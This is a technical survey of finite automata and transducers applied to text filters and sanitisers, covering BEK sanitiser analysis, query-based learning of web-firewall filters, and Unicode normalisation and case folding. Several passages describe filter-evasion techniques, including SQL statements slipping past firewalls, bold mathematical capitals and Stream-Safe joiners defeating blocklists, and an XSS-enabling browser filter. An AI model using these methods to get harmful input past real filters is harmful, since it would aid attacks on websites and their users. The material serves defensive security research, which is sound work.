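Both r3 and r4 are accepting states, but the machine can leave r3. If the text stops after "ΦΩΣ", it counts as forbidden, but a following G makes it permissible. A filter that checks text as it arrives therefore has to wait for the next character before giving a final verdict, whereas with case folding it could decide at the last letter of the word. A sender can prolong the wait with any number of full stops or invisible characters.

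Guesses also complicate exceptions, because swapping accepting and non-accepting states gives the complement only for a deterministic automaton. Pulling back the complement of B gives the texts that the filter allows without converting the automaton to a deterministic one, and takes at most m × n states.

Guessing can greatly reduce the memory a transducer needs. Veanes and colleagues describe a function, GetTags, that extracts every piece of text of the form `<x>`, where x is any one character other than `<`. A deterministic transducer has to store x until it reads the next character, because it should output x only if that character is `>`. With 16-bit characters, this makes it 2¹⁶ times as large as the version that guesses whether `>` will follow, which needs four states. A deterministic automaton for the pullback only has to store the state that the filter would reach after reading x,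 so the bound (n + 1)⁴ holds for an alphabet of any size.

### Conditions instead of characters

In the previous section, the table for "kiss" stayed small because all characters that behave alike shared one column. This doesn't work for a transducer that lower-cases text. It writes a different letter for each capital, so almost no two capitals can share a column, even where they lead to the same state.

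Symbolic transducers solve this by putting a condition and a formula on each transition. For example, the single transition "if x lies between A and Z, write x + 32" covers 26 characters. Veanes and colleagues describe a program that converts text from UTF-16, which stores characters in 16-bit units, to UTF-8. Its symbolic transducer has 5 states and 16 rules, one of which covers 1,024 characters. An ordinary transducer needs 2¹⁶ transitions to do the same.

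Symbolic automata have conditions on their transitions but produce no output. In *Applications of Symbolic Finite Automata* (2013), Veanes builds one for strings of emoticons, which UTF-16 stores as pairs of units. It checks that one unit equals D83D and that the next lies between DE00 and DE4F. Other conditions are longer. The pattern `\w`, which matches any letter, digit or similar character, covers 47,057 Unicode characters in 323 separate ranges.

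The algorithms need to combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and to check whether any character satisfies the result. Programs called SMT solvers can do this for many kinds of formulas. Veanes illustrates this with an encoder that replaces each control character (codes 0 to 32) with `&#`, two digits and a semicolon. To analyse running the encoder twice, the algorithm feeds this rule's output back into the rule. The rule would then have to apply to a digit, but digits have codes from 48 to 57, so the condition is impossible and the solver discards the transition.

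*The power of symbolic automata and transducers*, a survey by D’Antoni and Veanes (2017), reports that symbolic automata remain closed under union, intersection and complement, and that symbolic transducers remain closed under composition, so the pullback construction still works. However, symbolic automata can't always recognise forward images. For example, if a transducer writes every character twice, a machine that recognises its outputs has to check that neighbouring characters are equal, and a condition on one character at a time can't express that. If conditions can compare neighbours, no algorithm can decide in general whether two such automata accept a common string. Because Unicode is finite, an ordinary automaton can recognise the doubled texts, but it needs a separate state for each of more than a million characters.

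The survey also covers transducers with registers, which store characters or numbers while reading. They suit a program that turns `&#48;` into 0, since it must collect up to six digits before it can write anything. But most useful questions about these transducers are undecidable, including whether a given one accepts any input.

### Testing sanitisers with BEK

These machines came into use through web security. In a cross-site scripting attack, someone submits text containing code, for example in a comment, and the website shows the text to other visitors, whose browsers run the code. Websites use sanitisers to prevent this. A common one, HTMLEncode, turns `<` into `&lt;`, which browsers display as `<` but do not treat as the start of a tag.

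*Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* (Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues, 2011) introduced a small programming language for sanitisers. A BEK program reads text one character at a time and can keep yes-or-no variables, such as whether the last character was a backslash. One compiler turns the program into a symbolic transducer in which each reachable combination of these values is a state. Another turns the program into JavaScript or C#, so that a website can run the code that the engineers analysed.

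The basic test checks whether two sanitisers are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Veanes and colleagues describe an algorithm that runs both transducers on the same input and pairs their states. When one transducer has written more than the other, the algorithm stores the surplus with the pair of states. For example, if one has written `&lt;` and the other only `&`, the surplus is `lt;`. The sanitisers differ if their outputs disagree at some position, or if a surplus remains when both have finished. They also differ if the search reaches the same pair of states with two different surpluses, because the remaining output could make up for only one of them. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of rules. The method requires single-valued transducers, since no algorithm can decide equivalence for transducers in general.

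Two other tests reduce to this one. A sanitiser is idempotent if running it twice gives the same result as running it once. To test this, BEK composes the transducer with itself and compares the result with the original. Two sanitisers commute if their order makes no difference. To test this, BEK composes them in both orders and compares the results. Both properties matter because programmers lose track of what has already run. In an earlier study of a large web application, some of the same researchers found that it often applied a non-idempotent sanitiser twice and applied different sanitisers in varying orders.

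The commutativity test is also useful for normalisers. Lower-casing and deleting spaces do not commute, because "ΦΩΣ ΕΝΑ" becomes "φωςενα" if it is lower-cased first and "φωσενα" if the space is deleted first. Case folding does commute with deleting spaces.

The remaining test checks whether any input can make the sanitiser produce a given dangerous string. It is a pullback in which B contains only that string. If the pullback is empty, no such input exists. Otherwise, any path to an accepting state gives an attack input.

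Veanes and colleagues used a pullback in a similar way to find a bug in GetTags. They computed the set of all texts that contain a tag but from which the function extracts nothing. The result was an automaton with eight states, which accepts `<a<a>`, among other texts. If GetTags reads a `<` after `<a`, where a `>` would complete the tag, it returns to its initial state and misses the new tag that this `<` begins. Changing one line fixed the bug, and the same check can confirm that no such text remains.

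### What the tests found

Hooimeijer and colleagues translated sanitisers from several sources into BEK. They extracted 21 filters from Internet Explorer 8, of which 17 fitted the language. The other four had to store an unlimited number of characters. They also collected seven versions of HTMLEncode, three of which they had commissioned from freelance programmers with the same written specification. These are the main results, on a laptop of the time:

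| Test | Sanitisers | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order matter? | 17 Internet Explorer filters | no, for any of the 136 pairs | about 2 seconds |
| Do they commute? | 7 versions of HTMLEncode | yes, for 12 of 42 ordered pairs | under 1 minute |
| Are they equivalent? | the same 7 | four are, the other three each differ from all the rest | under 1 minute |
| Can they output known attack strings? | the same 7 | none in ordinary page text; six could in HTML attributes | 36 to 39 seconds per set of strings |

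According to the paper's abstract, the equivalence test takes less than ten seconds. The 12 commuting pairs are exactly those formed by the four equivalent encoders, which commute because a function always commutes with itself. Changing the order of any two encoders that differ can change the output.

Some of the differences were security holes. One encoder left single quotes unchanged, and an attacker had recently used the same omission against Google Analytics. Hooimeijer and colleagues also compared two official Microsoft encoders and found in less than a second that only one escaped single quotes.

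None of the seven encoders was idempotent. Each turns `&` into `&amp;`, which contains another `&`, so a second pass produces `&amp;amp;` and the visitor sees the wrong text. In a separate set of 24 sanitisers, 19 were idempotent, but 17 of those were the Internet Explorer filters. Only two of the other seven sanitisers were idempotent.

Two of the 24 were reversible, meaning that the input can always be recovered from the output. Only a program that never changes its input can be both idempotent and reversible, because if N(N(x)) = N(x) and no two texts share an output, then N(x) = x for every x. The results list one program, escapeMetaAndLink, as both, which can only be correct if it leaves every input unchanged. A normaliser that merges different spellings can be idempotent but not reversible.

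Security researchers had found the most striking failure separately from these tests. Internet Explorer's filter looked for signs of an attack in incoming pages and altered the suspicious parts. These changes turned some harmless pages, which contained no JavaScript, into pages with working JavaScript. An attacker could write such a page, and the filter in the visitor's browser would complete the attack.

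A filter can pass checks for idempotence and order and still turn a harmless page into a harmful one. For example, a filter that makes a page dangerous on the first pass and leaves it unchanged on the second is still idempotent. If H is the set of harmful pages, one has to check whether N⁻¹(H), the set of inputs that the filter N maps into H, contains anything outside H. When H is regular and N is a transducer, one can check this with an automaton. However, H is hard to describe because it depends on how browsers interpret pages. Hooimeijer and colleagues looked into modelling the browser engine WebKit and found that several of its functions needed features that BEK did not have.

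They also translated the sanitisers by hand, so all the results depend on the translations being faithful. Each translation took several hours, and the seven encoders took about three days in total.

### A computer-checked construction

Tools like BEK can contain bugs, which would undermine what they prove about sanitisers. Kan (2025) addresses this in *Certified Symbolic Transducer with Applications in String Solving* using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Kan proves that a product of a symbolic transducer and an automaton accepts exactly the strings that the transducer can output when its input comes from the automaton's language. Kan also proves that an executable algorithm builds the same product.

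The theorems assume that the transducer and the automaton are well formed, and the executable version also needs finite sets of states and transitions. A helper function that applies an output rule to a set of characters must return the union of the results for the individual characters. The development contains almost 7,500 lines of proof, and Kan found the correctness of the abstract product the hardest part.

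This product computes the forward image, whereas a filter needs the pullback. In principle, an engineer can compute the pullback by reversing the transducer, swapping what it reads with what it writes. Kan's definition allows such machines, because a transition may read nothing and may write any character from a set. For example, a reversed case-folding transducer could read an s and write s, S or a long s. The engineer would still have to prove that the reversed table matches her normaliser.

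Kan used the product to build a string solver, a program that decides whether any strings satisfy a list of equations. The solver ran on 421 problems from a public collection, all of which involved replacing part of a string. It reached an answer on 403 of them, in about 0.3 seconds on average. The other 18 were inconclusive because of its method for combining equations, not because of the transducers.

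The proof does not cover the code that reads the problem files and turns regular expressions into automata. The solver also interprets "replace" differently from the standard, which replaces only the first match. Kan's transducer may replace any one match, so it can turn "2024,2025" into "2024,NUM". As a result, the solver finds a solution to a problem for which another solver, cvc5, correctly reports none. The proof does not rule out this error because it guarantees only that the program follows its own definition of "replace".

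### Learning a filter from outside

All of this requires the filter's source code. An outsider can only send texts and see which ones get through. In *Back in Black* (2016), Argyros, Stais and colleagues studied how much of a filter can be reconstructed this way. Such tests reveal the pullback, because the outsider sees the raw texts and verdicts but not the normalised text in between. If the pullback is regular, there is a finite automaton to learn.

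Dana Angluin published the classical learning algorithm in 1987. It treats two beginnings of a text as leading to different states if the filter blocks one and allows the other when the same continuation is added to both. The algorithm collects beginnings and continuations until it can fill in a transition table, then builds an automaton from the table. If it is given a counterexample, a text on which the automaton is wrong, it uses that text to find a new state and repeats the process.

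To complete the table, the algorithm has to try every character in every state. For n states and k characters, an improved version needs up to about n²(k + 1) queries, not counting the work on counterexamples. Even the five-state filter for "kiss" could need almost 28 million queries if its alphabet is all of Unicode.

Argyros and colleagues developed a version for symbolic automata. It assumes that most characters lead from a given state to the same next state, and it records an exception only when a counterexample reveals one. They tested it on 15 filters from the web firewalls ModSecurity and PHPIDS, with 7 to 179 states and an alphabet of 92 characters. On average, it needed about 15 times fewer queries than the classical algorithm, though the reduction ranged from a factor of 2.5 to 35. The smallest filter took 118 queries with individual texts, and one with 135 states took 433,177.

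In these experiments, the researchers knew the filters, so they could compute perfect counterexamples. An outsider can't do this, so Argyros and colleagues instead use a grammar that generates attack strings. Their program picks an attack that the current model would let through and sends it to the real filter. If the attack gets through, the program has found a way past the filter. Otherwise, the model was wrong, and the program improves it. The program stops when the model blocks every attack in the grammar.

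With this method, the models recovered about 90% of the filters' states on average. For the filter with 179 states, the program found only about 9% of them, while the other 14 results ranged from 81% to 100%. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers used each filter's own language as the grammar. A real tester has to write a grammar without knowing what the filter looks for.

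The method was better at finding inputs that get past a filter, and attackers can use it for this too. Argyros and colleagues ran it with a grammar for the database language SQL against five firewalls. For each one, it found a valid statement that got through. Four let through the statement `open a`, which the symbolic version found after three queries. The fifth took 40 queries.

A learned model remains an approximation no matter how many queries are used to build it. A filter might behave differently after one long secret string, and the number of queries needed to find that string can grow exponentially with its length. The model also can't be relied on for texts outside the grammar, because the program stops once the model covers the grammar.

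The researchers extended the method to sanitisers, where the outsider sees the output text instead of a verdict. They learned models of seven HTML encoders, including those of Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft Outlook, and compared them with BEK. The only idempotent encoder was a PHP function with an option that leaves existing codes such as `&amp;` unchanged. It must read several characters ahead to recognise these codes, whereas the other encoders can work with a single state. The Twitter and Facebook models agreed with each other and with a standard PHP encoder. When two models differ, BEK produces a string that shows the difference, which anyone can check by sending the string to both services. Agreement between models can't be checked this way, and the services may still differ on an untested string.

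## Unicode normalisation: reordering, recomposition and versions

Unicode often has more than one way to write the same text. The letter Ç can be a single code point or a C followed by a combining cedilla, and the ohm sign has its own code point although it is the same character as the Greek capital omega. A filter that compares code points treats these spellings as different. Unicode defines four normal forms to remove such differences. All four include a sorting step that no finite-state transducer can perform. The pullback of a regular blocked set is still regular, but proving this requires a new construction, which can produce an enormous automaton.

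### The four forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings, such as the two spellings of Ç, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility-equivalent strings, such as ¼ and 1/4, may differ in appearance and sometimes in meaning. NFD and NFC remove only canonical differences, while NFKD and NFKC remove both kinds. The conversion has up to three steps:

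1. Decompose. Replace each character with its decomposition, and repeat until nothing decomposes further. The K forms also use compatibility decompositions, which turn the fi ligature into "fi".
2. Sort the combining marks. Every character has a combining class from 0 to 254. Letters, digits and some marks have class 0, and Unicode calls them starters. Most accents below a letter have class 220 and most accents above it have class 230. Wherever a mark comes directly before a mark with a lower class other than 0, swap the two, and repeat until no such pair remains.
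3. Recompose (NFC and NFKC only). Go through the text from left to right and merge each character with the last starter before it, if Unicode has a composite for the pair and nothing between them blocks the merger. Another starter blocks it, and so does a mark of the same or a higher class.

Normalisation never swaps two marks of the same class, because the order of two accents stacked above a letter affects how they look. A dot above and a dot below don't overlap, so their order doesn't matter. The Unicode Consortium warns of exceptions, particularly in Hebrew and Arabic, where marks of different classes can interact visually.

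Decomposition, reordering and recomposition can together move an accent from one code point to another. For example, Ḋ (D with a dot above) followed by a combining dot below decomposes into D, dot above, dot below. Sorting swaps the dots, and recomposition then merges the D with the dot below, giving Ḍ followed by a combining dot above.

| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ångström sign (U+212B) | A + ring | Å (U+00C5) | A + ring | Å (U+00C5) |
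| Ḋ + dot below | D + dot below + dot above | Ḍ + dot above | D + dot below + dot above | Ḍ + dot above |
| Ä + ffi ligature | A + umlaut + ffi ligature | Ä + ffi ligature | A + umlaut + "ffi" | Ä + "ffi" |
| half-width カ + half-width voicing mark | unchanged | unchanged | カ + voicing mark | ガ |

Unicode excludes some characters from recomposition, including the ohm sign, the ångström sign and the Devanagari letter qa (U+0958). According to the Unicode Consortium, these characters can't occur in any of the four normalisation forms, so a blocklist entry that contains one of them never matches normalised text unless someone normalises the entry too.

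The choice between a C form and a D form also affects what a filter catches. Suppose a filter blocks texts that contain "spam", and a sender writes "spaṃ" with a dot under the m. In NFC, ṃ is a single character, so the filter doesn't find a match. In NFD, the text is "spam" followed by a dot, so the filter blocks it. If the dot is under the s instead, the NFD text is s, dot, p, a, m, and the filter doesn't block it. A filter that should ignore accents has to decompose the text and then delete the marks.

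Each normalisation form is idempotent, and any chain of normalisations is equivalent to a single one. The equivalent form is a K form if any step in the chain was a K form, and a composed form if the last step was a composed form. For example, NFKD followed by NFC is equivalent to NFKC.

### None of the forms is a homomorphism

Decomposition replaces each character with a fixed string, so it is a homomorphism. Sorting and recomposition are not, and a table in the standard shows this with pairs of strings that are each normalised, but whose concatenation is not:

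| Form | First string | Second string | Normal form of the two joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | a + circumflex | dot below | a + dot below + circumflex |
| NFC | a | circumflex | â |
| NFC | ᄀ | ᅡ + ᆨ | 각 |

In the last row, three Korean letters merge into one syllable. The same examples also rule out NFKD and NFKC, because none of these characters has a compatibility decomposition. Cutting a normalised text is safe, however, because any piece of it is also normalised.

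### Sorting is not a finite-state transduction

Lower-casing isn't a homomorphism either, but a transducer can do it by guessing what follows a sigma. Sorting marks is harder. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a digit 2 followed by 10,000 umlauts, a dot below and a digit 3. The dot below has to move directly after the 2, so a program that goes through the text once must read all 10,003 characters before it can output the result.

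A transducer can handle this text by guessing that a dot below will come later. After the 2, it writes the dot and then copies the umlauts. When the dot arrives in the input, it writes nothing, and if no dot arrives, the run fails. This works for any fixed number of late dots. If the number has no limit, the transducer would have to keep count of the dots it has already written, which it can't do with a fixed number of states.

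To turn this into a proof, write u for an umlaut and b for a dot below. Let R be the set of alternating strings: the empty string, ub, ubub, ububub and so on. R is regular, since an automaton only has to check that the two marks alternate and that the string ends in b. Sorting turns n copies of ub into n dots followed by n umlauts, so the sorted strings form the set

S = { bⁿuⁿ : n ≥ 0 }.

If a finite-state transducer could sort, we could run it in parallel with the automaton for R and keep only the transducer's output. This would give a nondeterministic finite automaton for S, so S would be regular.

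But S is not regular. Suppose an automaton with k states recognised it. Two different strings among the k + 1 strings b⁰, b¹, …, bᵏ, say bⁱ and bʲ, would have to lead to the same state. After i umlauts were added to each, the automaton would either accept both strings or reject both, although bⁱuⁱ is in S and bʲuⁱ is not. So no finite-state transducer can sort marks. The proof covers all four forms, because these strings contain no letter for a mark to merge with.

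### Why the pullback is regular anyway

The proof above takes a regular set of raw texts and looks at the results of sorting it. A filter needs the other direction, from a regular set of sorted texts back to the raw texts. This direction works because sorting keeps marks of the same class in order. A sorted run of marks consists of the marks of the lowest class in their original order, then those of the next class, and so on. For example, the run umlaut, dot below, acute, cedilla splits into three subsequences:

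- class 202: cedilla
- class 220: dot below
- class 230: umlaut, acute

The sorted run joins them in this order.

Let M be an automaton with n states and transition function δ that recognises the blocked set B on sorted text. The effect of a string of marks w on M is the function that sends each state q to δ*(q, w), which can be written as a list of n states. If another mark a follows, replacing each state r in the list with δ(r, a) gives the new list, so w itself is no longer needed.

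The raw automaton stores the state p that M had reached after the last starter, together with one effect for each class. It works as follows:

- After a starter, every effect is the identity, which sends each state to itself.
- When the automaton reads a mark of class c, it updates the effect for c and leaves the others alone.
- When it reads a starter, it applies the effects to p in order of class, lets M read the starter from the resulting state, stores the new state as p and resets the effects.
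- At the end of the text, it applies the effects to p and accepts if the result is an accepting state of M.

If w₁, w₂, …, wₖ are the subsequences for the k classes, applying their effects in order leads to δ*(p, w₁w₂…wₖ), which is the state M reaches on the sorted run. The raw automaton therefore accepts x exactly when the sorted form of x is in B. It has finitely many states, so the pullback is regular.

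There are n possibilities for p and nⁿ possible effects for each class. This gives at most

n × (nⁿ)ᵏ = nᵏⁿ⁺¹

states. A five-state filter and two classes of marks already give 5¹¹ = 48,828,125. With all 254 possible non-zero classes, the bound has 889 digits, so nobody could build the full table.

### A pattern that needs six states

The bound counts combinations that most patterns never use. Suppose that B contains the texts in which a q is directly followed by a dot below and then a dot above. This takes four states on sorted text. Unicode has no precomposed letters based on q, so recomposition makes no difference, and the following automaton for raw text works for both NFD and NFC:

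| State | Progress so far | on q | on dot below | on dot above | on another mark of class 1–229 | on another mark of class 230 | on a mark of class 231–254 | on another starter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | no q that can still match | t1 | t0 | t0 | t0 | t0 | t0 | t0 |
| t1 | q | t1 | t2 | t3 | t0 | t0 | t1 | t0 |
| t2 | q, dot below | t1 | t0 | t4 | t0 | t0 | t2 | t0 |
| t3 | q, dot above | t1 | t4 | t3 | t0 | t3 | t3 | t0 |
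| t4 | q with both dots | t5 | t0 | t4 | t0 | t4 | t4 | t5 |
| t5 | match confirmed | t5 | t5 | t5 | t5 | t5 | t5 | t5 |

Both t4 and t5 are accepting states, but a match in t4 is not final until the next starter arrives, because a further mark can still undo it. If a second dot below arrives, sorting puts it between the first dot below and the dot above, and the automaton returns to t0.

Some patterns need a very large automaton. Let B contain a single string, a letter with k marks from k different classes. The number of states grows linearly with k if the text is sorted. In raw text the marks can come in any order, so the automaton has to store which ones it has already read. That takes at least 2ᵏ states, or more than a million for 20 marks.

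Normalising a copy of the text and matching that copy avoids the large automaton. Some of the guarantees don't need it either. If both blocklists use the same normaliser, the regression check only has to look for a normalised string that the old list blocks and the new one allows, because every normalised string is its own normal form. *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (de Colnet, Meel and Mathur, 2025) uses the fact that the sorted strings form a regular language with a compact description. For NFD, the Unicode Consortium publishes a quick check that amounts to an automaton for the normalised strings. It reads a text once and stores only the class of the previous character, so it needs at most 256 states. It returns "no" if it finds a character that can't occur in NFD or a mark whose class is lower than that of the character before it.

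### Blocklist entries in the wrong order

An engineer might want to write patterns with combining marks in any order and have the filter block every equivalent text. This is easy for a single string, because she can sort its marks first, but if a pattern contains repetition, the set of equivalent texts may not be regular.

The theory of traces, developed to describe programs running in parallel, covers this case. Maarand and Uustalu (2019), in *Reordering Derivatives of Trace Closures of Regular Languages (Full Version)*, start from a relation that specifies which letters are independent, meaning that they may swap places when adjacent. A trace is a set of strings that such swaps turn into one another. The closure of a language adds every string that these swaps can produce from its members. For Unicode, two marks are independent if they have different non-zero classes.

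De Colnet and colleagues give the example of the regular language (abc)*, with all three letters independent. Its closure is the set of all strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, which no finite automaton can recognise. Similarly, if u is an umlaut and b is a dot below, the closure of (ub)* is the set of all strings of these marks with as many umlauts as dots, which no finite automaton can recognise either.

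This doesn't contradict the result about pullbacks. The pullback of (ub)* contains the texts whose sorted form is in (ub)*. The only sorted string in (ub)* is the empty one, so the pullback contains only the empty string and is regular. For the same reason, (ub)* is useless as a blocklist pattern for normalised text.

Maarand and Uustalu show that the closure is regular if the expression is star-connected, which roughly means that no repeated part can be split into pieces that swap freely. The pattern (ub)* is not star-connected, but (aub)*, which repeats the letter a with its two marks, is, because neither mark can move past the letter. Its closure is (aub|abu)*. Patterns that repeat whole letters with their accents therefore have regular closures, whatever order the accents are in, but patterns that repeat only the accents may not.

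### Continuity

A normaliser's pullbacks can be regular even if no finite-state transducer computes it, as with sorting. Cadilhac, Carton and Paperman (2018), in *Continuity of Functional Transducers*, call a function continuous for a class of languages if the pullback of every language in the class is also in the class. Every regular blocked set has an equivalent raw-text automaton exactly when the normaliser is continuous for the regular languages.

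Applying continuous functions in sequence gives a continuous function. Decomposition is continuous because it is a homomorphism, and sorting is continuous by the construction with effects, so NFD and NFKD are continuous. Cadilhac and colleagues also prove that the continuous functions are the largest class that one can chain freely without producing a yes-or-no test outside the regular languages.

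This class is much larger than the class of finite-state transducers. For example, no transducer can compute the function that turns a string of n a's into a string of n! a's, because a transducer writes only a limited amount for each character it reads. But a regular language over one letter consists of finitely many sets of the form "length i, i + j, i + 2j, …". Once n is large enough, n! is a multiple of j, so each such set contains either all the remaining outputs or none of them. The pullback is therefore regular.

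Cadilhac and colleagues replace n! with g(n)!, where g can be any strictly increasing function on the whole numbers. There are uncountably many choices of g but only countably many programs, so some of the resulting continuous functions can't be computed. Continuity guarantees that a raw-text automaton exists for each regular blocked set, but not that anyone can find it. For sorting, the construction with effects produces it.

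### Recomposition as a guess

NFC and NFKC still need the third step, recomposition. A transducer can do this on sorted text by guessing, although the mark to be merged may come after marks that stay. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a z is followed by a short stroke overlay, a cedilla, an umlaut below and an acute. The first three marks don't combine with z, but the acute does, and nothing blocks it, so the result is ź followed by the other three marks.

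When the transducer reads the z, it has one transition that writes z and others that write ź, ž and every other composite based on z. It stores which character it wrote and copies the marks that don't merge with the z. When it reads the acute, the run that wrote ź writes nothing and continues, while the run that wrote z fails because the standard requires the z and the acute to merge. If the next starter arrives without an acute before it, the run that wrote ź fails instead. Exactly one run succeeds on any text.

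Some composites combine a letter with more than one mark. An E followed by a macron and then a grave becomes the single character Ḕ. With the grave first, the result is È followed by a macron, because the two accents have the same class and so their order matters. The transducer therefore has to store how much of the composite has arrived, as well as the class of the last mark it copied, which determines whether a later mark is blocked. For Korean syllables, it has to guess the letters that follow, but the number of possible syllables is finite, at 11,172.

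The pullback for NFC starts from recomposition, because a chain of steps is pulled back from the last step to the first. This gives a nondeterministic automaton, but the construction for sorting needs a deterministic one. An engineer therefore has to determinise the automaton first, which raises the bound on the number of states further.

### The Stream-Safe limit

Runs of thousands of marks have no practical use, but a program that accepts any Unicode text has to be able to sort them. The Unicode Consortium therefore defines a Stream-Safe Text Format, which allows at most 30 non-starters in a row, counted after compatibility decomposition. To produce this format, a program counts the marks as it reads, inserts a combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) before any mark that would exceed the limit, and then restarts the count. The joiner is an invisible character of class 0, so no mark can move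 past it.

With this limit, a program needs only a small buffer, and sorting becomes a finite-state transduction. If umlauts and dots below are the only marks, 496 states are enough to record how many of each the program has read. Unicode has hundreds of marks, so there are far too many possible runs to list in a table, but the program still needs to store only 30 characters at a time.

The format does not change ordinary text, but it does change texts with longer runs, and the result is not canonically equivalent to the original. In the example with 10,000 umlauts, the program inserts 333 joiners. The last ten umlauts follow the final joiner, and the dot below can move only past those ten, so it never reaches the 2.

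This gives a sender a way around the filter for q with two dots. A q followed by 30 dots above and a dot below is in the pullback for NFD, because sorting moves the dot below next to the q. If the filter first converts the text to the Stream-Safe format, a joiner separates the dot below from the rest, and the filter finds no match. Normalising before inserting the joiners preserves the match, but the program still has to sort the long run. Refusing any text with more than 30 marks in a row is probably better. An automaton can check this by counting to 31, and the limit does not affect ordinary text.

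### Folding and normalising in the right order

Many filters both normalise text and fold case. The Unicode Consortium warns that case folding does not preserve normal forms. For example, the letter ǰ is a single character in NFC, but full case folding turns it into a j followed by a combining caron. A filter that converts the text to NFC, folds it and then searches for ǰ will never find it. Normalising after folding solves this.

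In rare cases, text needs normalising before case folding as well as after, because of the small iota that Greek writes under a vowel (U+0345). This iota is a combining mark of class 240, but case folding turns it into an ordinary iota, which is a starter. If a text contains an alpha, this mark and an acute, in that order, normalising first moves the acute next to the alpha, and folding then gives "άι". Folding first leaves the acute on the new iota, which gives "αί". For comparisons that ignore case and canonical differences, the standard therefore uses NFD, then folding, then NFD again.

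Compatibility characters need another round. The square MHz sign (U+3392) is a single character that contains capital letters, but it has no case folding of its own:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| NFD | ㎒ |
| fold case | ㎒ |
| NFKD | MHz |
| fold case | mhz |
| NFKD | mhz |

A filter that stops after the third step misses the sign when it searches for "mhz". The same mistake lets senders hide ordinary words. Unicode's bold mathematical capitals have no case folding, but the K forms turn them into plain capitals. If a filter folds case, then applies NFKC and searches for "spam", a sender can evade it by writing 𝐒𝐏𝐀𝐌, which becomes "SPAM" and doesn't match. All five steps in the table are continuous, so the complete sequence still has regular pullbacks.

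Unicode's rule R5 (NFKC_Casefold) simplifies the comparison of identifiers, such as user names. Its table already contains the results of the repeated steps, so the MHz sign maps directly to "mhz". Each identifier needs only NFD, one table lookup per character and a final NFC before comparison.

NFKC_Casefold deletes ignorable characters, including the zero-width joiner, the variation selectors, which select a character's form, and the combining grapheme joiner. A program that makes a text Stream-Safe and then applies NFKC_Casefold therefore deletes the combining grapheme joiners it has just inserted, and the final NFC step may again have to sort a run of combining marks of any length.

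Deleting these characters can also remove signs of an attack. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, point out that misplaced invisible characters, such as a variation selector that follows another variation selector, can hide information from users. They propose that software should display such characters as a missing glyph, usually an empty box, instead of ignoring them. A filter that uses NFKC_Casefold can still detect consecutive variation selectors with a separate rule that matches a simple regular pattern in the raw text.

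### What changes between versions

Unicode 18.0 is the current version. Its release notice, published on the Unicode blog with Dawkins's *We're All in This Together* (2026), is dated 16 September 2026 and lists 13,007 new characters, 40 fewer than the beta announcement. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists no significant changes to the normalisation rules.

Since version 4.1, the Unicode Consortium has guaranteed that a text normalises to the same result in any two versions, provided that both assign all of its characters. To keep this promise, it has fixed the set of compositions. If a future version added a single character for Q with a caron, NFC would still produce a Q followed by a combining caron, because both already exist. The decompositions, combining classes and case foldings of new characters also become permanent on release, so the Consortium asks reviewers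 to check them during the beta period. An automaton for an older version therefore remains correct for every text that uses only that version's characters.

The guarantee doesn't cover characters that are unassigned in the filter's version of Unicode. Software treats an unassigned code point as a starter with no decomposition. Suppose a new version adds a mark of class 220, and a sender writes "cafe" followed by the new mark and an acute. Under the new version, the acute merges with the e, and NFC gives "café" followed by the new mark. Under an older version, the unassigned character keeps the acute from merging with the e, so a filter that searches NFC text for "café" misses the word.

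For protocols that can't accept differences between Unicode versions, the Unicode Consortium defines a Normalization Process for Stabilized Strings. It works like ordinary normalisation but stops with an error at any unassigned character. If it succeeds, the result never changes under later versions. For example, a program based on Unicode 4.0 must reject text containing the dotless j (U+0237), which version 4.1 added. A raw-text automaton needs one more column in its transition table for unassigned characters, leading from every state to a state that rejects the text.

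However, the filter also rejects legitimate new characters until someone updates it. ICU, a widely used library for handling Unicode text, adopted version 18.0 in its release of 27 October 2026, 41 days after the standard came out. The new characters include a sign for the UAE dirham. A payment site that used the stabilised process with the previous ICU release would have rejected every message containing this sign. Letting unknown characters through may be the smaller risk for such a site, while a system that accepts only user names can reject them with little harm.

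A normaliser with current tables can still produce wrong output if it skips characters that are already in composed form, as many programs do to save time. According to the Unicode Consortium, version 16.0 added characters in three scripts (Kirat Rai, Tulu-Tigalari and Gurung Khema) for which this shortcut can fail. The normalisation algorithm didn't change, but for the first time some composites that are valid in NFC have to change when certain characters come before them.

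The standard explains the problem with two letters, A and B, and three composites, [AB], [BB] and [ABB]. [BB] is in NFC on its own, but A + [BB] should become [ABB], because the full decomposition is A, B, B and recomposition starts from the left. A program that treats [BB] as finished leaves A + [BB] unchanged. B + [BB] should also change, to [BB] + B. If several [BB] follow, the extra B at the front shifts every pair, so the program can't limit its correction to the first two characters. A transducer can handle this by recording only whether the current B is the first or the second of a pair.

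A filter with this kind of bug may treat two equivalent texts differently, and a sender can choose the one that gets through. The bug also makes a correct raw-text automaton disagree with the filter it was meant to replace, because the automaton follows the standard and the filter's library does not. The Unicode Consortium provides a file of test cases, NormalizationTest.txt, and requires every normaliser to reproduce its results. Running these tests after each library update can reveal such errors, but passing them does not prove that the library handles every text correctly.

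## Repeated removal and nested decoding: where finite automata stop sufficing

Suppose a sanitiser reads a text once from left to right and deletes every "cat". In "ccatat", it deletes the "cat" in the middle, and the remaining letters form a new "cat". MITRE's *CWE-182*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers failures of this kind. One of its examples is a filter against directory traversal, an attack that uses `../` in a file path to leave the folder that users may read. The filter turned `.../...//` into `../`.

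Deleting a single character can't produce that character again, but it can complete a different forbidden string. OpenSSF's *pyscg-0044*, a secure-coding guideline for Python, gives the example of `<script生>`, which becomes `<script>` when a program strips the Chinese character. Checking the text after the deletion catches this. Deleting "cat" can produce "cat" again, so the obvious solution is to repeat the deletion until nothing changes. The output then never contains "cat", but there may no longer be a finite automaton that gives the same results on the raw text.

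### Deleting "cat" until none is left

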